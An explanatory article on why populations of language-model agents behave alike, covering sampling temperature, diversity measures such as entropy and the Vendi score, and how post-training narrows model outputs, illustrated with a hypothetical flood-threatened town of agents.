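# Homogenisation in populations of language-model agents, and why they may fail to register change

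## What it means for agents to behave alike

A large language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given text. A language-model agent uses such a model in a loop, repeatedly receiving a description of a situation, choosing an action or writing a message, and receiving the result. Researchers and companies put many agents into one setting, where they play the residents of a town, sit as a review panel or write software together. These agents often act more alike than the people they stand in for. *Homogenisation* means that the agents' outputs differ little, or differ less over time. A further worry is that agents this similar will all miss the same event when it should have changed what they were doing. But homogenisation and failure to react can each occur without the other.

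### From context to action

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that assembles the model's input, calls the model, carries out the action in its output and repeats the cycle. The model's *context* is all the text it receives before producing an output. The model is a function f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, and it keeps nothing between calls. An agent can therefore take earlier events into account only if the harness includes a record of them in the current context.

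A hypothetical town has 20 agents, all running on one model. Each has a *persona*, a description in the prompt of the person it plays, such as a baker, a ferryman or a retired nurse. In every round, each agent receives its persona, the town noticeboard and a list of its own earlier actions, then acts once. For the first five rounds, the noticeboard carries prices and gossip. In round 6, it carries a warning that the river will flood the whole town by evening.

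Start with the baker in round 1, whose context ends with the words "Today I will". The model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*. Suppose only three tokens matter: "open" (the shop), with a score of 3, "visit" (a neighbour), with 2, and "leave" (town), with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. At T = 0.5 they are 88%, 12% and 0.2%, and at T = 2 they are 55%, 33% and 12%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and the same context yields the same output each time. At very high temperatures, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, the occasional draw of a very improbable token can ruin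 a text.

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the baker's action is complete. The harness carries out the action and writes the result (the baker opened the shop and sold 40 loaves) into the context for round 2.

Changing the temperature does not change the order of the three options. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains in its account of sampling, temperature controls how widely the draw ranges over the distribution and does not affect what the model has learned. For "leave" to rank above "open", the scores must change, and while the agent is running, only a change in the context can change them. The flood warning, if it works, must therefore work by changing the scores.

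Users do not always control the temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores the setting.

The scores come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and match people's preferences, a stage called *post-training*. In *Position*, a paper on using models to simulate human research subjects, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the sameness of model outputs to the objectives of both stages.

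### Alike in what respect?

If the baker's first round were replayed 20 times with an identical context, at T = 1 and with the scores above, the baker would open the shop in around 14 replays, visit a neighbour in around five and perhaps leave town in one. This variety between repeated samples comes entirely from the random draw.

A model's outputs can be narrow even when variety is wanted. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked three commercial models for a metaphor involving time and found that with ordinary sampling the answers kept returning to rivers. Raising the temperature helps less than one might expect. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model trained for diversity and sampled at 0.8 produced more varied stories than a comparison model at 1.2. Higher temperatures slightly widened the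 range of names, styles and tones in the trained model's stories, but barely changed the range of genres.

Comparing the baker with the ferryman and the nurse in round 3 is different, because their differing contexts give them some reason not to act alike. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of agents failing to differ. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

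These agents ran on the same model and had barely started, so their contexts must have been almost identical. Their branch names were therefore much like 30 samples from a single distribution. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this because their backgrounds will differ, though much less than people would. A harder test is whether agents with different jobs and histories also act alike.

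Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They built panels of agents to review code, job applicants and scientific papers. In the basic version, the members of a panel were copies of one model that differed only in persona and objective; one code reviewer looked for security flaws, another for readability. Over five rounds of exchange, the variance among the members' scores fell, in most settings to about half its starting value or less. The team ran each panel ten times with different random seeds. The scores and the syntax of the code differed between runs, but the members still converged within each run. A population can therefore vary between runs and still be uniform within each one.

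A single agent can also behave alike over time, by repeating its own actions. Our baker opens the shop in every round from 1 to 5. That may be what bakers do, and a simulated baker who changed trades on the second morning would be less realistic. The repetition may also be an effect of the list of past actions in the context, which by round 5 shows the same entry four times. Repetition by individual agents is weak evidence of how alike the population is at any one moment. Twenty agents can each stick to a different routine, which keeps the population varied. They can also all go to market one day and all go to church the next, so that the town is uniform every day even though no agent repeats itself.

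Finding out whether the warning causes the town to respond takes a second run that is identical except that no warning appears. *Responsiveness* is the difference between the two runs. Suppose eight agents leave in round 6 of the run with the warning, and seven leave for a market upriver in the run without it. The warning then caused only one additional departure, although the first run by itself would look like a partial success.

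Measuring how alike agents are does not show whether they respond to change. Suppose that all 20 agents in a town open their shops for five rounds, then all leave in round 6 as the water rises. They behave identically and are fully responsive. Now suppose that the baker keeps baking, the ferryman keeps ferrying and the nurse keeps calling on patients as the water rises. Any measure of *behavioural diversity*, meaning the spread of actions, positions or meanings across a population, would give the second town the better score, even though its agents did not respond to the flood.

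The word *inertia* is used in different senses. Ganesh and colleagues say that a panel shows inertia when its average score moves less between one pair of rounds than between the previous pair. A panel that finds the right answer and stays there has inertia in this sense, even though nothing has happened that it should react to. Other work uses the word for resistance to evidence, which is much closer to failing to register change.

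### When sameness is a fault

Whether it is good for agents to behave alike depends on the purpose. If all 20 agents leave a flooding town, that is an excellent result if the goal is to get everyone out. It is probably a bad result if emergency planners are using the agents to estimate how many real residents would heed a warning, since some people stay to guard their house or look for a pet.

Jain and colleagues make the same argument about single questions. They sort tasks into eight types, according to what would count as a meaningful difference between two answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time. When asked how many divisors 196 has, a model should always say nine but may use different methods. If it is asked for a riddle or a Mother's Day gift, it fails if it always gives the same reply. To check the scheme, they had 22 people judge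 105 pairs of responses. Half the people were given the scheme's definitions and half were not. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the scheme seems to capture what people already mean by "different". The study was small and left out the mathematical problems because the judges lacked the training.

Simulating a human population is the clearest case in which agents must vary to be accurate. Anthis and colleagues define diversity as the extent to which a simulation matches the variation of the human population. By that definition a simulation can also vary too much, though the usual error is too little variation. They describe an experiment with a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent's number. Human choices spread widely, with a median of 17, while the models almost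 always picked 19 or 20.

An average can hide this. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show the choices that people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, made in another number game. The model reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66, but seldom made the less popular ones in between. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona". Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed explicitly checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. They also warn that varied personas do not guarantee varied behaviour, so a researcher who has described 20 different people still has to check what the 20 agents did.

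Some simulations need little variety among their agents. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when every household follows the same rule, and variety may also matter little to someone who only wants to know whether a stable outcome exists. I think a simulation of a flood evacuation needs more variety, because the evacuation's course depends on who moves early and who waits.

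Panels of checkers need a different kind of variety. Their members need to fail on different occasions, but they don't need to resemble any human population. Suppose three agents read the river gauge and each misses a faulty reading one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If the three are effectively one agent, they all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third readers add only false confidence.

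When agents search for new ideas, the main harm of behaving alike is wasted effort. Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents could talk to one another throughout. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

### Algorithmic monoculture

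Concern about shared judgement is older than language-model agents. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) start with the example of farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region planted with a single crop, and show that a shared algorithm can do harm without any such shock. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Every ranking contains some error. If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas its own evaluators would judge the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, there is always an algorithm that is more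 accurate than the evaluators and that each firm does best to adopt, even though the firms would make better hires overall if neither used it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the danger to overall welfare there does not seem grave. Raghavan has since reconsidered the wider case against monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms would. Hedden and Raghavan find two objections about information stronger: a single algorithm loses the benefit of pooling different judgements, and it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over uncertain ones. Even these objections weaken if someone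 can combine the various algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

The gauge readers face the pooling problem directly. But agents may have more ways to become alike than the firms in the 2021 model, which choose once and never confer. Agents may read one another's messages and their own past actions.

### Similarity bias and its neighbours

"Similarity bias" has no settled technical meaning in research on agents. Here it means an agent's tendency to produce output closer to that of other agents, or to its own earlier output, than the situation warrants. Twenty agents fleeing a flood do not show similarity bias, and neither does a baker agent that bakes every morning until the flood warning comes, because in both cases the situation warrants the similar behaviour.

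Behaving alike is different from favouring agents that seem similar to oneself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that models can treat a signal of high similarity to another agent as sufficient reason to cooperate with it. The signal can be inaccurate, since models sometimes rated themselves as quite similar to agents that behaved very differently.

"Homogeneity bias" is a different concept, meaning the portrayal of some social groups as more uniform than others. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. In five of the six, stories about Black people resembled one another more than stories about White people did. The same was true of women compared with men in five of the six. Lee and Jeon tested whether this was because the models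 sampled words from a narrower range for some groups. They found no such difference between men and women in any model, and no consistent difference by race, which would explain why earlier attempts to remove the bias by adjusting the temperature had failed.

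## Measuring how varied a population is

Lee and Jeon needed a measure of how similar two stories were before they could compare stories about different groups. The usual measure depends on what the agents produce, which may be a position on a question, an action from a short list or a page of text. We can illustrate these measures with four agents from the flood town: the baker, the ferryman, the nurse and a schoolteacher.

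### Positions on a scale

Suppose the town debates whether to build a flood wall, and each agent's stance is a number from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean:

σ² = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

If the baker and the ferryman are at −1 and the other two are at +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the highest possible value on this scale. If the two pairs are at −0.5 and +0.5, the variance is 0.25. If all four agree, it is 0.

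Variance is 0 whenever all the agents agree, whatever position they hold. Four agents that have compromised on neutral have the same variance as four that have all ended at +1. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, therefore use variance together with extremity, the mean distance from neutral, (1/N) Σ|x_i|. Extremity is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is also 1 when the agents are split between −1 and +1, so the researchers also count how many agents remain on each side.

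The measurement also requires labelling each text with a stance. Fadel and colleagues used a second language model for this, giving it only the topic and one text at a time. One of the team labelled 1,473 of the same texts on a seven-step scale. The two labels matched exactly in 62% of cases and were within one step of each other in 92.5%. Most of the model's errors were labels that were too extreme, which may slightly inflate the extremity figures.

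### Types of action

Opening a shop, visiting a neighbour and leaving town have no natural order, so there is no mean to measure from. *Entropy* uses the share of agents in each group, p_i:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

When all four agents do the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two actions, H is 1 bit, and if each does something different, H is 2 bits. If three open their shops and one leaves, H = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits.

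*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) uses this three-and-one case to show that entropy ignores how much agents differ: it is 0.811 whether the odd one out differs enormously or hardly at all. The paper instead uses *hierarchic social entropy*, a measure from research on robot swarms, which groups the agents at every possible distance threshold and integrates the resulting entropies. An outlier at distance d from three identical agents stays separate at every threshold below d, so the total is 0.811 × d, or 0.08 at distance 0.1 and 0.73 at distance 0.9.

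Measured variety also depends on which agents the researcher pools. *Not a Monolith* (2026), a study of cooperation among agents built on Chinese models, sorts 25 strategies for each of three attitudes into ten bins by how often they cooperate. For Qwen3-Max with its default prompt, the average entropy within an attitude is 0, because each attitude's 25 strategies all fell into one bin. But the mean cooperation rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 higher for its cooperative agents than for its aggressive ones, so pooling the attitudes would have given the same strategies a positive entropy.

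### Distance between texts

Messages seldom fall into neat types. Researchers usually pass them through an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the cosine is the distance d. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) gives the usual average over all pairs:

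D = [2 / n(n − 1)] Σ_{i<j} d_ij

As Huot and colleagues point out, the mean pairwise distance D doesn't distinguish a population split into two tight clusters from one that is evenly spread. Suppose the baker and the ferryman post the same text, and the nurse and the schoolteacher both post another that has nothing in common with it. Of the six pairs, two are at distance 0 and four at distance 1, so D = 4/6 = 0.67. D is also 0.67 if all four texts differ and every pair is 0.67 apart.

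D also rises more slowly as variety grows. In a large population split into equal camps with nothing in common, D is about 0.5 for two camps, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles when the number of such camps doubles. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every two items, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of items n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ_i are never negative and sum to 1. Each eigenvalue can be read as the share of the population that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

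VS = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

Ecologists use the same construction to count the "effective number" of species in a habitat. For the two camps of two, the table is

| | Baker | Ferryman | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferryman | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each block of four 1s has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so dividing the whole matrix by 4 gives eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, and the score is exp(ln 2) = 2, so the population counts as two distinct agents. If all four texts are identical, the table contains only 1s, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is exp(0) = 1. For the even scatter, where every pair has a similarity of one third, one eigenvalue is 0.5, the other three are 1/6, and the score is 3.46.

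| Four agents | Entropy (bits) | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| All different, every pair 0.67 apart | 2 | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| All unrelated | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Real items are usually related to some degree, so scores tend to fall well below the number of items. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) scored sets of four languages by their grammatical features. Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German came to 1.3 effective languages. Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba, which belong to four different families, came to only 2.4.

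If 19 agents post the same text and one posts something unrelated, the ordinary Vendi score is only 1.22, though a researcher may care a great deal about the one dissenter. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score to a family with an adjustable order q, (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)). Lower orders give more weight to rare items, and higher orders give more to duplicates. The same 20 agents score 1.85 at order 0.1 and 1.05 at infinite order.

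Diversity scores from populations of different sizes aren't comparable. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score rises with the number of samples, even when they all come from the same source. To compare a town of 20 agents with a town of 10, one should score samples of 10 agents from the larger town.

### Which difference matters

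The choice of embedding model determines which differences are measured. Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi scores were 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With an embedding of writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. The models' essays were therefore almost as varied as people's in meaning but far less varied in style. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that the score's absolute value depends on the embedding, so the 89.0 and the 3.3 can't be compared with each other.

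Su and colleagues' software offers 22 measures because the field has not settled on one. Researchers could therefore pick whichever measure gives the answer they want. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) addresses this by fixing a set of measures in advance. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied five measures to the same pools of human and model ideas and concluded that the measures captured different aspects of diversity and did not establish a single true gap between humans and models.

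For a panel of checkers, difference in meaning may be the wrong kind altogether. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' replies compress together. With C for compressed length in bytes, the distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two replies that compress to 100 bytes each and 120 bytes together have a distance of 0.2. If they compress to 190 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the distance that the replies' length and letter frequencies alone would predict. Across 38 models, pairs that were further apart by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten families of test questions, though the association was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Distance in meaning did not predict fewer shared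 errors once they held the compression measure fixed. Panels of five models chosen for compression diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable panels. The models were answering set questions, so the result may not carry over to agents that use tools or confer.

### Why each agent can pass and the population fail

The obvious check on a persona is fidelity, meaning how well the agent matches its description. Suppose ten agents have outgoing personas and ten have shy ones. On a personality questionnaire, every outgoing agent gives the most sociable answer to every question, and every shy agent gives the least sociable. All 20 pass, but they give only two different sets of answers. The check compares each agent only with its own description, so it does not measure how closely the agents resemble one another.

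Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this loss of difference *persona collapse*. They add that exaggeration can help agents pass the test, because pushing outgoing and shy agents to opposite ends of the scale keeps them in the right order. Their alternative treats each agent's answers to 44 questions as the coordinates of a point in 44-dimensional space and describes the whole cloud of points. People's answers to the same questions form a second cloud.

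*Coverage* is the extent to which the agents reach the places where people are. Around each human point, draw a ball that just reaches that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one agent:

Cov = (1/N_h) Σ_j 1[dist(x_j, agents) ≤ r_k(x_j)]

Here N_h is the number of people, r_k(x_j) is the radius of person j's ball, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If ten people have scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 on a single question, and k = 1, every ball has radius 1. When all 20 agents score 4.5, they lie in the balls around 4 and 5, so coverage is 0.2. Moving one agent to 8 adds the balls around 7, 8 and 9 and raises coverage to 0.5, although the other 19 agents are still identical.

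*Uniformity* picks up that sort of clumping. (The word refers to an even spread, which is almost the opposite of a "uniform" population in the everyday sense.) Choose m random places in the region the agents occupy and measure the distance u from each to the nearest agent. Then choose m agents and measure the distance w from each to its nearest fellow agent. The Hopkins statistic is

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

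If the random places average 1 unit from the nearest agent (u) and the agents average 1 unit from their nearest neighbour (w), H is 0.5, as for a random scatter. If the agents are tightly clumped, with u averaging 3 and w averaging 0.5, H is 3/3.5 = 0.86. A value near 1 means the agents are clumped, and a value near 0 means they are spaced unnaturally evenly, as on a grid.

*Complexity* estimates how many independent ways the agents differ. A town might be well spread out and yet vary only in how agreeable each resident is, with every other answer following from that. The estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k from an agent to its k nearest neighbours:

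LID = −[ (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{ℓ=1}^{k−1} ln(r_ℓ / r_k) ]⁻¹

LID stands for local intrinsic dimension. Five neighbours spaced evenly along a line, at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, give about 1.2. In a plane, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, so five of them might lie at 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24, which gives about 2.5. Xiao and colleagues drew a single line that wound past most of the human points. Its coverage was 0.89, and only the complexity measure detected the problem. A complex population can also have low coverage. In their tests, the most complex population of personality answers reached just 6% of the human neighbourhoods.

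### When the numbers mislead

Counting words is the easiest way to measure variety in text and probably the worst. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to write sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. In one set, the replies range from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" In another, all five amount to "Not much". A common measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, gives 0.88 (22/25) for the first set and 0.80 (16/20) for the second, so five paraphrases of one idea score nearly as well as five ideas. Embedding measures did better in Tevet and Berant's tests, and human judges did much better still. But people find it hard to judge more than about ten replies at once, and they give a set a lower diversity score when its quality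 is poor.

In long conversations, measures of variety in words and in meaning can move in opposite directions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, while the range of meanings in equal-sized blocks of text narrowed slightly. With Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the distance in meaning between later rounds and the opening ones fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

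Measures of meaning can also mislead. When Kong and colleagues trained a model to be more diverse, separate runs became less similar, but the transcripts showed that each had degenerated into its own repetitive and often nonsensical text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that similar wording can also hide differences in reasoning, and recommend reading the outputs as well as scoring them.

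Very different populations can have nearly the same effective number, even when their answers are labelled correctly. If 100 agents split into two equal camps, the effective number, calculated as the exponential of the entropy, is 2. If 87 agents say the same thing and the other 13 each say something different, it is 2.05. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore read the effective number alongside the share of the most common answer. They also argue that no measure of sameness in meaning has yet been validated at the scale on which researchers now use it.

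### What to compare the figure with

Twenty posts about a flood will resemble one another because they share a topic, a language and an approximate length. A similarity figure should therefore be compared with a *null*, the value expected if the agents had no special tendency to agree. Schaeffer and colleagues show how much the choice of null matters. Replies to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the team separated the ideas. A similarity of 0.8 is far above the first figure but only somewhat above the second, which is one reason for the dispute over whether separate models form an "Artificial Hivemind".

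Measures of shared error also need a baseline for chance agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou correct for this with κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). If two gauge readers make the same mistake in 40% of the cases where at least one is wrong, and 25% would be expected by chance, κ is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2.

The null for similarity came from models' replies, so it includes any style that the models share. Only a human sample can show whether people given the same task would have differed more. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that measuring model outputs alone cannot show whether they are more alike than people's outputs ordinarily are. Kong and colleagues compared their agents' conversations with Reddit threads of the same length on the same topics, and the Reddit threads varied more in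 meaning. Wu and colleagues compare both the mean and the variance with human data, because a population can have a realistic variance around the wrong mean.

Good human samples are hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online writers and discarded it, suspecting that language models had written most of the submissions. Xiao and colleagues compared personas from many countries with 2,058 real respondents, all from the United States. They expect a worldwide sample would have made the models look worse.

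A *solo reference* answers a different question: how much of the sameness comes from interaction? Fadel and colleagues run each group twice from an identical first round. In one run, the agents read their neighbours' messages. In the other, each agent reads only its own. The loss due to interaction is

C = σ²(solo, last round) − σ²(group, last round)

Suppose variance falls from 0.55 to 0.10 in the flood-wall debate, and from 0.55 to 0.30 when the same agents work alone. Of the 0.45 lost in the debate, 0.25 would have been lost anyway, so C, the loss attributed to discussion, is 0.20. Solo agents in Fadel and colleagues' experiment lost 44% of their variance on average, so the correction can be large. It doesn't explain why solo agents lose variance, which may be due to the model's biases or to each agent rereading its earlier writing.

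## Shared training: why separate models give similar answers

Agents that never exchange a message can still give the same answer, because the models behind them already favour it. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples. When a user asks for a random weekday, Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answers Wednesday about 80% of the time. When a user asks Google's Gemma-3 for a city, the same four cities make up 75% of its answers. Two agents that each use Qwen3 to pick a weekday will both answer Wednesday about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), whereas two weekdays picked uniformly at random would match 20% of the time.

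Giving each agent a different company's model would help if the models had different favourites. Often they have the same ones.

### How rewards concentrate probability

A model that learned perfectly from its first stage of training would reproduce the frequencies in its text. If half the writers who describe time compare it to a river, so would half the model's answers. Post-training changes those frequencies. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which answers people like, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from, the *reference*. The training maximises

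Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

Here q(y) is the old model's probability of answer y, p(y) is the new model's, and r(y) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model.

At the best p, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The quantity r(y) − β ln[p(y)/q(y)] must therefore have the same value, c, for every answer. Rearranging gives ln[p(y)/q(y)] = (r(y) − c)/β, and so

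p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives the same optimum and adds that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from the preferred pairs without a separate reward model, aims at it too under certain assumptions.

Suppose a model knows three metaphors for time, and β is 0.25:

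| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 0.92 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| Weaver | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The chance that two independent agents agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. This is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 before training and about 0.85 afterwards. The thief's reward was only modestly lower, but the exponential turns that gap into a large gap in probability.

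A heavier penalty weakens the effect. With β at 1, the new probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and two agents agree 51% of the time. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the river. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this result as ignoring minority preferences.

The reference model also matters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer about the flood wall and 40% prefer another, but the reference model already gives the first answer 90% of the time. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the two sets of shares, giving 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the first answer and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the second. The trained model therefore gives the second answer only about 7% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one answer almost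 all the time and training on preferences can't bring the other back.

Reward training can also make a model's answers more varied. If β is 1 and the rewards in the table are reversed, with 1 for the weaver and 0 for the river, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, and agreement falls from 38% to 33%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the general point that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward and the reference.

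So far, both agents have run on the same model. Two separate models could each become narrow and yet agree less. Suppose one company trains its model with the rewards in the table, and another uses the same rewards except that the thief gets 1 and the river 0.5. The second model will choose the thief 81% of the time and the river 18%, and the two companies' agents will agree only 23% of the time. For separate models to converge, their training must push them towards the same answers.

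### Base models and their post-trained versions

To measure the effects of post-training, researchers need a base model (one that has had only the first stage of training) and each of its later versions. The Allen Institute for AI published all of these for its Olmo 3 family. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing.

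Two of the three model lines studied, Think and Instruct, went through the same training stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate example answers, DPO trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for good answers. The Think models, which reason at length before answering, imitated about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct models imitated examples from a wider range of sources. The third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

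| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety in meaning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains, was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from the finished Think or Instruct model. Wording often became more varied at the same time. In the Think model's stories, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

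The largest loss of variety came from imitation, a stage that uses no rewards, so the formula above can be only part of the explanation. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the two teachers, whose answers covered a small part of the possible range. As evidence, they note that the Instruct line started from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when trained on broader data. But the two lines differed in other ways, and retraining a narrowed model may restore some variety whatever the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

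RL-Zero does not fit the theory well. It had no KL penalty, and the optimum without one is a single answer, yet it kept nearly all of its variety. This is probably because many of its rewards came from automatic checks. A checker that gives every correct answer the same mark does not push the model towards any one of them. The amount of variety kept depended on the kind of check. Versions rewarded for passing code tests kept 88% of the base model's variety, and the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. The variety came with lower accuracy, as RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think.

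Losing variety is sometimes an improvement, as when a model stops making five different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. By that measure, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding test, and under 10% on another. Stories can't be filtered this way because they have no correct answer. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their variety on stories, yet a judging model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads a single story therefore gets a better one, and the formula is noticeable only after reading many.

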